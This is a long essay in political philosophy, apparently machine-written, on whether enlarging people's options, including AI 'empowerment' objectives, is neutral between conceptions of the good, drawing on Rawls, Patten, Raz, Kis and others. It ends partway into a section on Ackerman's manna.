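# Whether maximising options or empowerment is neutral between conceptions of the good

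## The argument that more options favour no way of life

In political philosophy, neutrality between conceptions of the good means that a government, or anyone else with power over other people, should not take sides on which ways of life are better. One popular way to pursue neutrality is to give people more options. On this view, a government that builds a school or pays everyone a monthly income does not tell anybody what to live for, because anyone can use an education or an income. Philosophers have debated this view for decades. It now matters to some engineers too, because they are building software meant to increase what its users can do, whatever their goals.

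A *conception of the good* is a person's view of what makes a life worth living, with the aims and attachments that follow from it. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, the philosopher John Rawls (1981) says that it normally includes a scheme of aims pursued for their own sake, a desire for certain people and associations to flourish, and a religious, philosophical or moral picture of our relation to the world that makes sense of these aims and attachments. People can have a conception of the good without ever having put it into words.

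An *option* is something a person could do or have, and her *option set* consists of the alternatives open to her at a given time. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a stricter definition because it needs the terms for a proof. The options in a set must exclude one another and cover every case, so that the person always ends up with exactly one of them. On this definition, a prisoner with nowhere to go still has an option set with one member. Philosophers also differ over what it takes to have an option. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, counts what a person is actually able to do, so a law that opens the universities to everyone does not yet give somebody who cannot read the option of attending.

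*Autonomy* is, roughly, leading one's life on one's own terms. Accounts differ on what abilities, options and independence this requires. In machine learning, *empowerment* is a technical term for a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states.

### Why governments and engineers find the idea attractive

Governments rule people who disagree about how to live. Rawls traces liberalism to the wars of religion of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, before which people thought it impossible to cooperate on terms of mutual respect with those of another faith. He treats the disagreement as permanent because only an autocratic use of state power could remove it. A government that accepts this still has to serve its citizens, and a goal that does not depend on settling how they should live would help.

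More options looks like just such a goal. The United Nations Development Programme adopted it in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1990* (1990), which defines human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices" and adds that the choices people then make are their own concern. The agency's current explanation, UNDP's *What is human development?*, is blunter still: development is about more choice, and about giving people opportunities without insisting that they use them. It is easy to see the appeal for a body that has to work with secular and religious governments alike. (In UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) the goal is for people to live lives they value "and have reason to value". The added phrase leaves room for someone else to judge that what a person values is not worth valuing.)

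Supporters of a basic income make a similar appeal. In *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018) propose a regular payment to every individual, rich or poor, with no obligation to work. Homemakers, students and tramps would get it on the same terms as waged workers. Their stated aim is to give each person the real freedom to pursue her own conception of the good life. The review *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) reports that Van Parijs had earlier combined this aim with an explicit demand for neutrality, under which no particular view of the good life should determine what counts as a just society.

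Engineers may have only one user to please, but they do not know what she wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) start from the complaint that programming assistants suggest long blocks of code, which the user accepts and then has to repair where the assistant guessed her intention wrongly. Their assistant writes the predictable stretches and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. They train it without telling it what she is trying to build or asking it to infer this.

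Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the idea from one programmer to whole populations. They propose a *goal-agnostic objective* for machines, one that does not rely on knowing a person's actual goals, on the grounds that people's goals change and nobody can reliably identify them from outside. Their measure of a person's power must satisfy a condition they call Neutrality, which requires it to depend only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are.

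### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument behind these proposals goes like this:

1. Pursuing any conception of the good takes options.
2. A person can leave an unwanted option unused at no cost.
3. It is possible to measure options without relying on a conception of the good.
4. Whoever enlarges everyone's options, so measured, does at least as well by every conception of the good, and therefore favours none.

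Some notation shows why this argument looks so strong. Let *S* be a person's option set, and let *T* be a larger set that contains everything in *S*. Let *u*(*x*) be the worth of option *x* according to her conception of the good. If she picks the best option she has, then *S* is worth the largest *u*(*x*) in *S*, and *T* is worth the largest *u*(*x*) in *T*. *T* is worth at least as much as *S*, because every option in *S* is also in *T*. This holds for any *u*, so it seems that we can know, without examining anyone's conception of the good, that the larger set serves it at least as well.

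The calculation is correct, but it assumes that an option is worth the same in *T* as in *S*, which requires premise 2. It also assumes that *T* contains everything in *S*, whereas real policies usually remove some options while adding others. A new road, for example, gives commuters a quicker way to work but takes a field away from a farmer. Judging whether such a policy increases the total requires premise 3.

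Premise 1 is the safest of the four, since even a hermit needs somewhere to live alone. It would be false if people could pursue even one conception of the good with no options at all. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a person can need some options and have no use for more. Rawls makes a stronger claim about what he calls primary goods, such as liberties and income. He regards them as all-purpose means, useful whatever a person's conception of the good, although he writes that they serve "a sufficiently wide range of final ends", which is not quite every end.

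Rawls defended something close to premise 2 in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's course handout *Rawls on liberty* (2006). He imagines people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it or their own conception of the good. He concedes that some may later discover that, for religious or other reasons, they do not want more liberty or wealth. He argues that it is still rational for them to ask for the larger share, because nobody will compel them to accept it and nobody suffers from a greater liberty. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin examined this reasoning and rejected it. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* gives his target as the claim that an extra option can't make you worse off if you don't want it and will make you better off if you do. An option that makes a person worse off just by being there, even though she never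 takes it, would refute premise 2.

The philosopher Michael Garnett points out that premise 3 matters a great deal to liberals. Many of them believe both that a state should avoid worsening its citizens' position with respect to liberty and that it should stay neutral in their disputes about value. Anyone who believes both needs a neutral way of ranking sets of opportunities. UNDP did not have one in 1990. Its index combined life expectancy, literacy and income, and it admitted that nobody had yet designed a quantitative measure of human freedom. It also called some choices, including a long and healthy life, the "most critical". Most people would agree, but that is a judgement about what matters, not a count of options. Premise 3 is false if every usable measure has to weight options by their importance and the weights have to come from somebody's conception of the good.

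The remaining question is whether the "therefore" in premise 4 is justified. Suppose a policy leaves every conception of the good at least as well served as before, but nearly all of the gain goes to the followers of one of them. If this favours them, premise 4 is false. Whether it does depends on what neutrality requires, since people use the word to describe the reasons for a policy, its effects, or how much it helps each side.

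### Three lives and one job offer

Three imaginary people make the argument easier to test.

A *novice* wants to enter an enclosed religious order for life. She will live inside its walls, own nothing herself, and promise obedience to her superiors. A *farmer* wants to keep the family farm. His grandparents worked it, and he hopes his children will too. A *graduate* wants to keep changing careers. She has taught and sold insurance, and she would consider it a failure to know today what she'll be doing in ten years.

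Now suppose a company in the nearest city offers each of them the same well-paid two-year job. They have a month to decide, and nobody will hold a refusal against them.

The job offer plainly makes the graduate better off. She may take it, and if she doesn't, she can still use it to ask another employer for more money. She also learns something about what she could earn and who would hire her.

The farmer will turn the offer down. By the calculation above, he has gained and lost nothing, and that may be right. But the offer might change how staying feels. Until now he farmed because his family did, and now farming means giving up a salary that his wife or his bank manager can quote to him. If the company makes the same offer to every young person in the valley, he may also struggle to find help with the harvest, and would then be worse off because of the options other people took. On the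 other hand, if the company would let him work only in the winter, the wages might save the farm. It's hard to predict which of these will happen, and the number of options he has does not settle it.

The novice is the hardest case. Before she takes her vows, the offer is one more thing to renounce, and she might even be glad to have something substantial to give up. After her vows, a standing offer that she could really accept keeps open the question of a career, and she wanted a life in which that question no longer comes up. In the notation, her *u* attaches to living in the convent with no way back, and the larger set no longer contains that option.

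The company has treated the graduate, the farmer and the novice alike if we only count options, since each has one more job to choose from. But judged by each person's own values, the graduate has gained a good deal, the farmer has gained little or nothing, and the novice may be worse off.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the farmer is still on his farm and the novice can throw the letter away. Stopping the company from making offers in order to spare the novice would mean restricting everyone for her sake, which is hardly neutral towards the graduate. On this view, withholding options takes sides at least as much as providing them does. This may well be true, but it supports the claim that providing options is the fairest policy available, which it could be without being neutral.

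### Three claims about the value of options

People who say that options are valuable may mean that options are useful, that choosing is good in itself, or that the more options a person has, the better. A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The most modest of these claims is that options are useful. Like money, they are useful even to someone who doesn't know what she will use them for. Schmidt borrows the comparison from the philosopher Ian Carter: we value money partly as a means of satisfying whatever desires we have in the future. Schmidt adds that people typically underestimate how much they will change, so they have more reason to keep some choices open than they think. The farmer can accept all of this and insure his barn, and even the novice can accept it as a reason to wait before taking her vows.

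The claim that choosing is good in itself is much more contentious. On this view, a life is better because the person living it chose it, even if she would have ended up with exactly the same life anyway. Liberals disagree about this. According to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, some hold that a way of life has value only if the person living it chose it, while others reply that it can have value even if nobody has reflected on it and endorsed it. Some religious critics object more firmly, such as Aaron Neil, who argues in *Freedom Beyond Choice* that politicians on the left and the right treat free choice as society's highest good and forget about choosing the highest good itself, which for him is God.

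The novice would side with Neil, and the farmer, who never exactly chose farming, might be puzzled to hear that this counts against his life. So anyone who relies on the claim has already taken a position on what makes a life go well. A government that promoted choosing *because* choosing is good would be acting on *perfectionism*, the view that a state may promote ways of life because they are good and discourage others because they are not. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz said so openly. According to Wall (2022), in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Raz brought liberalism and perfectionism together by treating autonomy as a basic human good.

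The claim that more options are always better does not follow from either of the other claims. Water is useful, but that doesn't mean more water is always better. Even Schmidt, who argues that societies should go on expanding choice far beyond what well-off people in rich liberal countries now have, allows that more choice is sometimes worse all things considered. He also doubts that a fiftieth brand of bottled water adds any value. His opponents hold that expanding choice stops being an important goal somewhere near the level those well-off people already enjoy. Both sides can agree that options are useful while disagreeing about how far the benefits continue as options increase.

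The four-premise argument needs the first of these claims, that options are useful, and a more cautious version of the last, that an extra option never makes anyone worse off. It cannot also assume that choosing is good in itself, because the novice and the graduate disagree about that. This assumption is hard to avoid in practice. Schmidt, for example, values choice partly because it lets people experiment with ways of living and express their individuality, and because trying new things is fun. These are good reasons, and Schmidt does not offer them as neutral ones, but they largely describe the graduate's life, and the novice proposes to give up much of what they describe.

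## What it means to be neutral between ways of life

Philosophers disagree about what counts as taking sides between ways of life. Gaus (2003) remarks in *Liberal Neutrality* that most of his colleagues know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is much confusion about what it is. Philosophers have applied the word to the reasons for a law, its effects, the intentions of legislators, and the proper functions of the state.

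Patten (2012), in his own *Liberal Neutrality*, separates four kinds:

- *Neutrality of justification*: the reasons for a policy do not assume that one conception of the good is better than another.
- *Neutrality of aim*: nobody adopts the policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful.
- *Neutrality of effect*: the policy leaves every conception of the good equally easy to pursue, or equally likely to win adherents.
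- *Neutrality of treatment*: the policy helps or hinders every conception of the good to the same extent, whatever then becomes of each.

### One training scheme, four verdicts

Suppose a government pays for any adult to train for a new career because hospitals cannot find enough nurses and builders cannot find enough electricians. This reason involves no view about how people should live, so the scheme is neutral in its justification. It is also neutral in aim, as long as ministers only want to fill the vacancies and don't care whether the new nurses see nursing as a vocation or as a job to do for three years.

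The scheme is not neutral in its effects. The graduate can now keep changing careers at public expense. The farmer may find fewer young people willing to help with the harvest. The novice has no use for the scheme, and her order may lose recruits who would have joined if training had been expensive. The scheme is also not neutral in how it treats people, because the state pays for the graduate, but not the novice, to prepare for the life she wants.

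The government could treat people equally by offering every adult the same grant for any kind of preparation, including a trial period in a convent or a year on a parent's farm. The effects would still differ, because the graduate needs repeated training, while the farmer learned most of what he knows from his father for free.

A policy's justification and its aim are usually either both neutral or both not, but one can be neutral when the other isn't. A minister may have no opinion on whether a mobile life is better than a settled one, and still want more people to live a mobile life because the economy needs them to move. Her reasons are neutral, but her aim is to promote one way of life. Another minister may not mind whether a religious order grows or shrinks, but refuse to fund the novice's preparation because he thinks a convent teaches nothing worth learning. His aim is neutral, but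 his reason is a judgement about the value of the order's way of life.

### Dworkin and Rawls on neutral reasons

The best-known statement of neutrality comes from Ronald Dworkin's essay *Liberalism* (1978). (Gerald Dworkin, who argued that extra options can be harmful, is a different philosopher.) Ronald Dworkin argues that political decisions must be as independent as possible of any particular conception of the good life. Citizens disagree about how to live, and a government does not treat them as equals if it prefers one conception because officials think it superior, or because a larger or more powerful group holds it. The principle also protects people who have never thought much about how to live. Dworkin's examples include a scholar who values contemplation and a man who watches television, drinks beer and is quite sure that this is how to live.

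Dworkin's formula restricts the reasons for political decisions. An essay in The New York Review of Books likewise holds that the merits of a life that includes reading pornography cannot count as a justification for a law, whatever citizens privately think of that life. So the training scheme is acceptable if the government's reason is a shortage of nurses, but not if its reason is that a varied career makes for a richer life. The scheme could be identical in both cases, and the novice's order could lose the same number of recruits.

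Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, explains why a liberal might accept this. He distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state with neutral aims does not design its institutions to favour any religious, philosophical or moral doctrine, or to give more help to its followers. A state with neutral effects would also have to avoid making any doctrine more likely to gain followers, or compensate for having done so. Rawls requires neutrality of aim but not of effect, because any just constitution influences which ways of life survive and attract new people, and he thinks it futile to try to cancel this out. In his later work, as Patten notes, Rawls confined neutrality to constitutional essentials, so it might not apply to a scheme for training nurses at all.

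People may have grounds to complain about how a state affects their way of life, even though Rawls is surely right that no state can affect every way of life equally. If one way of training nurses would empty the farmer's valley and another would not, the government can choose the second without having to make its effects equal.

### Patten on neutral treatment

Patten thinks that neutral reasons are too easy to find. Legislators who have no idea whether the majority's religion is true might still make it the official religion because this will strengthen the authority of the state. Their reasons are neutral, yet establishing an official church is clearly taking sides. Neutrality of effect, by contrast, is too demanding, because hardly any policy achieves it. Even the basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their members than it would be if the law stopped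 people from leaving.

He therefore looks at what the state puts in. A philanthropist with two good projects can give each the same amount of money, or can give the usually different amounts that would make them equally successful. Neutral treatment resembles the equal gifts. A state that taxes the goods one way of life needs at 15 per cent and those a rival needs at 25 per cent treats them unequally, even if nobody changes how they live as a result. If a town opens a field to any team sport, it treats softball and cricket equally, even if too few residents want to play cricket to ever make up a game.

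The cricketers and the softball players have gained the same right to book the field. If that right counts as an option, both groups have gained one. But if an option has to be something a person is actually able to do, as Schmidt holds, only the softball players have gained one. So a policy can be neutral in treatment while giving new options to some people and not to others.

Patten also argues that an option can favour some people even if anybody can use it. Suppose a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. When other residents complain, the town replies that the facility is open to everybody. Any of them could take up lacrosse, but people have an interest in pursuing the conception of the good that they actually hold, which Patten calls self-determination, and the town has taxed them to advance somebody else's. The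 farmer could make the same complaint about a training scheme that he is free to join but has to pay for.

Neutrality here rests on fairness, the idea that everyone should have a fair opportunity for self-determination. Patten acknowledges that this value is not itself neutral. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, considers such an admission fatal because any justification for neutral politics must side with some conception of the good. But people often have partisan reasons for staying neutral. In Patten's example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden. Iwasa's point defeats the claim that neutrality rests on no values, but Patten doesn't make that claim. He accepts that other considerations can outweigh the reason to be neutral, and that this reason does not cover ways of life hostile to other people's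 self-determination.

### Raz on equal help and hindrance

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz (1986) opens his discussion of anti-perfectionism, the view that a state may not act on judgements about which ways of life are better, with a chapter on neutrality. According to Iwasa, Raz distinguishes a narrower version of neutrality, which covers only people's chances of living by the conceptions of the good they already have, from a wider version, which also covers how likely they are to adopt one conception rather than another. Raz assumes the wider version because supporters of neutrality say little that would favour the narrower one. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski objects that the wider version is an impossible burden and that liberals do not need it. Under the narrower version, a scheme that leaves existing members of the novice's order alone but draws away its future recruits does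 not violate neutrality.

On Raz's definition, someone is neutral between two parties only if he can affect their fortunes, helps or hinders them equally, and does so *because* the effect on them is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. If a government trained electricians to fill vacancies and then found that every way of life had gained equally, it would have achieved only what he calls by-product neutrality, because the equal effect was not its reason for acting.

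Neutrality in this sense can be unfair. Iwasa retells an example that Raz takes from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child will win. Either way he is neutral, but the younger child has good reason to feel badly treated. Raz concludes that in some cases nobody has any reason to be neutral.

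Raz's argument that strict neutrality is impossible starts from a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have sold both of them a useful commodity that only one was short of. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and could become neutral only by starting to supply it. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, starting to supply one side during the war would have broken Uruguay's neutrality. Which verdict is correct depends on the baseline, the situation with which we compare what Uruguay did. Raz holds that there are always different baselines that lead to conflicting verdicts, and no rational grounds for preferring one.

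Sadurski replies that the baseline is what each side expected. Both armies know who their suppliers are, and neither expected supplies from Uruguay. Iwasa answers that rational people in the same circumstances can have different expectations. That is a fair point, but Sadurski's reply still seems good enough for most wars. It works less well for a government that tries to expand people's options, because the policy itself partly determines whether citizens may expect the government to pay for their training.

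Raz and Sadurski also disagree about how much of life a competition between ways of life covers. A country that goes on selling food to one side in a war, but no weapons, is neutral in a narrow sense, since people need food whether or not they are at war. Raz thinks no resource is like food in this respect when the conflict is about how to live, because the pursuit of a good life involves the whole of life. Sadurski thinks most conceptions of the good require some specific resources but not others. He imagines a man who wants to become a priest in a militantly atheist state that won't allow it. Extra opportunities in sport, education or foreign travel will hardly satisfy him. Sadurski offers this example in defence of neutrality, but it counts against trying to achieve neutrality by increasing the number of options, because the state has given this man several new options while taking away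 the one he wants.

### Two options and twenty

An example shows how much depends on the choice of baseline and measure. An option is *usable* if it would serve the person's own conception of the good. Suppose the novice has 2 usable options, because two convents would accept her, and the graduate has 20. A government wants to enlarge their option sets equally.

If a novice has 2 usable options and a graduate has 20, the government could give each of them 2 more. The novice's options would then grow by 100 per cent and the graduate's by 10 per cent, so the graduate could complain that the government had favoured the novice. If the government doubled each set instead, both would gain in the same proportion, but the gap between them would grow from 18 to 36, so the novice could complain that the government had favoured the graduate.

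The novice ends up with 4 options either way, yet whether she has received equal treatment depends on what the government does for the graduate, and on whether equality means equal amounts or equal proportions. If it means equal totals instead, the novice should get 18 more options and the graduate none. But the novice intends to spend her life in one convent, so it's hard to see what she would do with 20 options.

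All of this takes the present as the baseline. Suppose that last year the government closed two other convents that would have accepted the novice, reducing her usable options from 4 to 2, while the graduate's stayed at 20. Adding 2 options to each is an equal gain relative to today, but relative to before the closures, the novice gains nothing and the graduate gains 2. Counting options cannot show which baseline is right.

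A theory of justice might provide the baseline. When Patten objects to the lacrosse facility, he assumes at first that the existing distribution of income and wealth is just, and he measures what the town adds and takes away against that distribution. This is probably the best answer to the baseline problem. But it means we can no longer use neutrality to decide how much each person should have had to begin with, because we have to settle that first with the theory of justice.

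Iwasa uses a different numerical argument to claim that neutrality is almost impossible in a society of any size. Suppose one person wants −4 units of a good and another wants 6, so a state that supplies 1 unit is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, the state now favours her, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 units would miss everyone's target by nearly the same distance, but it would be of no use to anybody. This is a good argument against exactly equal effects where one decision has to serve everyone, such as how late bars may stay open. It has much less force where a government can give different things to different people, and it doesn't affect neutrality of justification.

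### Arneson's attack

Supporters of neutrality often present it as religious tolerance extended to every controversy about how to live. Arneson (2003) rejects this proposal in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy*. The demand that policies have neutral effects is easy to criticise. Patten cites Arneson for the point that even uncontroversial liberal policies have unequal effects. For example, a fair distribution of resources makes life harder for people with expensive tastes.

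Arneson argues against requiring the state to act only on neutral reasons by imagining that it could use a windfall to subsidise opera at no cost to taxpayers. The windfall removes the usual complaint that the state is making people pay for other people's pleasures. If opera is valuable and supporting it costs nobody anything, it is hard to say why the state should not support it for that reason.

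This does not commit Arneson to a state that dictates how people live. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, groups him with Simon Caney and Joseph Chan, who would let the state promote the good life through moderate measures based on plausible, widely accepted judgements. One such judgement is that addiction to hard drugs is seriously harmful, and few people would want a government to claim to be neutral about that.

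Patten has the best reply to the opera case, though he concedes a good deal in making it. If the subsidy works, it will draw some people away from musicals. With smaller audiences, musicals may become more expensive and worse, which would leave those who love them and cannot stand opera worse off. Something similar happens whenever a government tries to improve people's tastes or habits, because it never persuades everybody, and those it fails to persuade find their way of life harder to sustain. One could add that the windfall isn't really free, because the state could have divided it equally among its citizens and let the opera lovers spend their shares on opera.

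Patten allows that a subsidy might be justified on balance if it saved opera from disappearing, but he insists that it would involve some unfairness, however slight. So Arneson's case succeeds against an absolute ban on acting for perfectionist reasons, but it doesn't show that the people who lose out have no complaint.

Gaus defends something closer to an absolute ban. On Mang's account of Gaus, political power is always coercive, and a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Everyone may value health and still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the illness, so laws against smoking are not justified. Mang replies that a state may rely on qualified judgements, such as that human relationships contribute to the good life of "most, if not all, people", though he grants that this may be false for some hermits.

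A similar judgement about options is that having more of them makes life better for most, if not all, people. That may be true, but a government that enlarged options for this reason would be acting on a view of the good life that does not hold for the novice. On Gaus's principle, it would owe her a conclusive reason to accept the policy.

### What each kind of neutrality requires of a policy of more options

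The four-premise argument concludes only that nobody will lose, whereas neutrality of effect and neutrality of treatment both require equal help. When the government doubled both sets, nobody lost, but the graduate gained ten times as many usable options as the novice. The argument therefore needs either a weaker idea of neutrality or a reason to think the help is equal.

Under neutrality of justification, a government may argue that options are useful, but not that a life full of choices is a better life. Its reasons for giving some options more weight than others must be neutral too. A government can support a great variety of lives for reasons that are not neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) points out that perfectionists can regard several kinds of life as equally good, or as too different to rank, so a perfectionist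 government might also support a great variety.

A government is neutral in aim only if it accepts whatever people do with their new options, including nothing. If ministers would call a training scheme a failure because people took one course each and then stayed in the same job until they retired, the ministers were trying to promote the graduate's way of life.

Neutral treatment requires comparable help for each conception of the good, and Patten describes three ways to provide it. A state can stay out of people's pursuits and apply the same general rules to all of them. It can supply things that nearly everyone uses, such as fire brigades and basic schooling. Or it can supply different things to different people, such as a skateboard park for some and a swimming pool for others. Policies that enlarge people's options usually use the second way, and they are neutral in treatment only if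 some goods serve nearly every way of life about equally. They also need a measure of how much help each way of life has received, which can't simply be how well each one does afterwards.

Neutrality of effect is the hardest kind to achieve. It requires every conception of the good to become easier to pursue by the same amount, measured from a baseline that somebody has to choose and defend. Raz's wider version also requires that no conception become more likely to attract followers unless its rivals do too. An extra option that harms a person who never takes it would breach this kind of neutrality, however good the reasons for providing it, unless it set every other way of life back equally.

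## Whether money, liberties and capabilities serve every life plan

Rawls's *primary goods* are the best-known attempt to list goods that serve nearly every way of life about equally. If the list does serve them this way, it supports the claim that everyone has reason to want more of the same few things, whatever they want from life. That claim is much stronger than the premise that everybody needs some options.

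### Why people behind the veil want more

In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose the rules from behind a *veil of ignorance*, knowing neither their place in society nor their aims. Hiding their aims may seem odd, since Rawls also holds people responsible for them. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, suggests that the aims are hidden because a person is responsible for her own religion but not for how many other people share it. If the choosers knew their aims, members of the largest group could hold out for rules that suited them.

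Someone who doesn't know whether she will want to pray, farm or get rich can't compare two sets of rules by how well they would serve her aims. Rawls has her compare them by the primary goods each would bring her, which include money, legal rights, freedoms, opportunities, positions of power and the *social bases of self-respect*, meaning whatever in a society gives people a sense of their own worth. He holds that a rational person wants these goods whatever else she wants, and prefers more of them to less. Because the chooser can't estimate her chances of ending up rich or poor, Rawls thinks she should be cautious and judge each set of rules by how the worst-off would do under it.

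According to Kis, this reasoning assumes that the choosers, who know nothing about their particular aims, can be certain that none of these aims will conflict with having more primary goods and override the wish for them. If even a few people will have such an aim, any chooser may turn out to be one of them, and asking for more might then be a mistake. So unless primary goods are neutral between conceptions of the good, the choosers cannot rationally settle on any rules.

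The choosers also have to agree on how to weigh these goods against each other. A journalist and a shopkeeper may both want free speech and a higher income, but the journalist might give up a lot of income for a little more free speech, and the shopkeeper might do the reverse. Rawls reduces the problem by ranking the goods. Basic liberties come first, then fair opportunities, then the income and other advantages of the worst-off. To be neutral, this ranking has to suit the shopkeeper as well as the journalist.

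### People who have less use for primary goods

Thomas Nagel argued in his 1973 review *Rawls on Justice* that primary goods are not neutral. He grants that they help with many individual plans, but says they do less for people who think a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one with particular economic relations or one whose members work together to develop the higher human capacities. According to Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Nagel worries that such people may find, once the veil of ignorance lifts, that they have committed themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

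The graduate can use her share of money and liberty to pay for the next training course wherever she lives. The farmer can use the same share to buy land and seed, but also needs neighbours who stay in the valley, which the share can't secure. The novice needs freedom of religion, very little money, and enough other women to keep a convent going. Doubling everyone's income would help the graduate a good deal, and it might even make it harder for the novice to find those women.

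Adina Schwartz went further in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). Her example is a person who discovers she is a socialist. On Piper's summary, Schwartz argues that choosers who prefer more primary goods will help to create a society based on a preference for more wealth, and that the socialist could not accept this. Rawls's usual answer, that nobody has to take a larger share than she wants, doesn't help the socialist much, because even if she gives her own money away, she still has to live among people who organise their work and towns around earning more.

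Kis also raises a difficulty about self-respect, which Rawls considers perhaps the most important primary good. For Rawls, people's sense of worth comes from having the same rights as everyone else and from joining others who share their aims. Kis imagines a critic who says self-respect should come from belonging to the community one was born into, with its traditions and its claims on one's time and property. A society of markets, private property and clubs that anyone can leave will provide plenty of the self-respect Rawls describes but rather little of the critic's kind. Rawls and the critic disagree about what people ought to take pride in, which is a question about the good life, so measuring who feels more confident can't settle it.

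### Three attempts to rescue the list

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 1975 that any rational person knows she might be wrong about how to live. She will therefore want free speech, to help her find out, and wealth, because it will be useful whatever she comes to believe. Kis answers with an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, the only life worth living is to work very hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits that she might become a hedonist in old age, but saving for that possibility would mean abandoning the life she believes in, because she would no longer be giving everything away. Kis compares her with a young Russian nobleman invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The nobleman expects to inherit large estates, and to have turned conservative by then, so he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that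 he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

Most people can follow Buchanan's advice without going against their beliefs, and many devout people have pensions. An ascetic cannot, because her conception of the good forbids having a pension, as does a novice's once she has promised to own nothing.

Will Kymlicka, a leading proponent of neutrality, offers another defence. He grants that a communal life is expensive when few people want to share it, but attributes the expense to other people's free choices. He argues that the distribution of primary goods is not unjust to socialists who cannot persuade enough people to join their community. Kis thinks this would be a good reply if people in a communal society would also knowingly choose to replace it with an individualist one. He doubts that markets usually take over this way.

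Applied to the farmer's valley, his account goes like this. The families share their surplus, so whoever has a bad year can live off the neighbours. One year, a family with a good crop sells part of it in town, on the assumption that everybody else will go on sharing. The other families with good crops assume the same and do the same. The next family to have a bad year has to borrow, and repaying the loan leaves it nothing to share later. Before long the sharing has stopped, although nobody wanted to end it. Kis also points out that refusing to join a commune inside a market society is different from refusing to live in a communal society, since the members of an isolated commune bear costs that they wouldn't bear if everyone lived that way. (He himself thinks the communalists are wrong. His point is that losing to the market does not prove it.)

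The last defence compares the people each society suits least: the poorest people in an individualist society who would rather live communally, and the poorest people in a communal society who would rather live independently. It asks which group bears the greater burden. Rawls's concern for the worst-off suggests this test, as does the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden others much more. Kis replies that the burden is a loss of self-respect, and that each side regards the other's loss as a mistake. He supposes that the two groups have the same income, which leaves little to compare except their disagreement. If one group were also hungrier or lonelier, his reply would be too quick, because both sides can recognise hunger.

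If all three rescues fail, Rawls faces a dilemma. If he keeps the veil of ignorance, the choosers know that more primary goods might not serve their aims, and they can't find out. If he lifts it, they know their aims, but they will bargain over the rules, and those with more bargaining power will get better terms.

### From every life plan to the needs of citizens

Rawls answered Nagel and Schwartz in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975). He explains that the wish for more primary goods belongs to the choosers behind the veil, and that people in the society they design may care much less about wealth. Piper also thinks these critics treat the choosers as continuous with the people who will later live under the rules. Wealth need not mean private fortunes either, because a church or a cooperative can hold it, and Rawls's principles allow either public or private ownership of industry. He argues that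 justice requires fairness to the people who hold conceptions of the good, not to the conceptions themselves. He doubts that we should always regret the loss of a way of life that cannot keep its followers under equal liberty and mutual toleration.

The reply about wealth largely answers Schwartz, since her socialist could live happily under Rawls's principles in a country with public industries and modest tastes. The reply about fairness, that the rules can be fair to the farmer even if his way of life dies out, is less reassuring for him. It may well be true, but anyone who gives this reply has given up the claim that primary goods serve every conception of the good equally well.

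Rawls later revised *A Theory of Justice* in response to criticism, including what it says about the nature and justification of primary goods. In his mature account they are what people need as citizens who are free and equal and who can take a full part in social cooperation throughout their lives. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* quotes this definition along with the list that goes with it:

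- basic rights and liberties
- freedom of movement and a free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities
- the powers of offices and positions of responsibility
- income and wealth
- the social bases of self-respect

This is a more defensible claim about the novice. As a nun, she has no use for a choice of occupation, but she might need one as a citizen, for instance if her order closed. The list now depends on an ideal of citizenship rather than a prediction about what everybody wants, and she can accept that ideal without thinking that a varied career is part of a good life.

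People's deepest convictions may still conflict with that ideal. On Kis's reading, Rawls expects constitutional democracy to resolve such conflicts over time. People try to keep their beliefs consistent, and because the institutions around them constantly reinforce their political beliefs, they tend to revise their other beliefs to match. In the end nearly everyone holds a conception of the good that fits the list. Kis doubts that people always resolve these conflicts in favour of their political beliefs. He also thinks that Rawls gives up too much, because a theory addressed to people who already live in a constitutional democracy and share its ideas can no longer be used to show why constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. If the list suits everyone only because the institutions have gradually led people to abandon the views it didn't suit, then it was not neutral towards those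 views.

### An auction on an island

Kis considers replacing the list with a single good so flexible that it can turn into anything. Bruce Ackerman, a legal theorist, calls this good *manna*. It serves every conception of the good by definition. But Kis objects that real people own land and tools rather than manna, so somebody still has to say when two different collections of goods are equal. (It would also leave Rawls without a reason to put free speech ahead of wealth, since people who want only manna would trade one for the other whenever the trade brought them more of it.)

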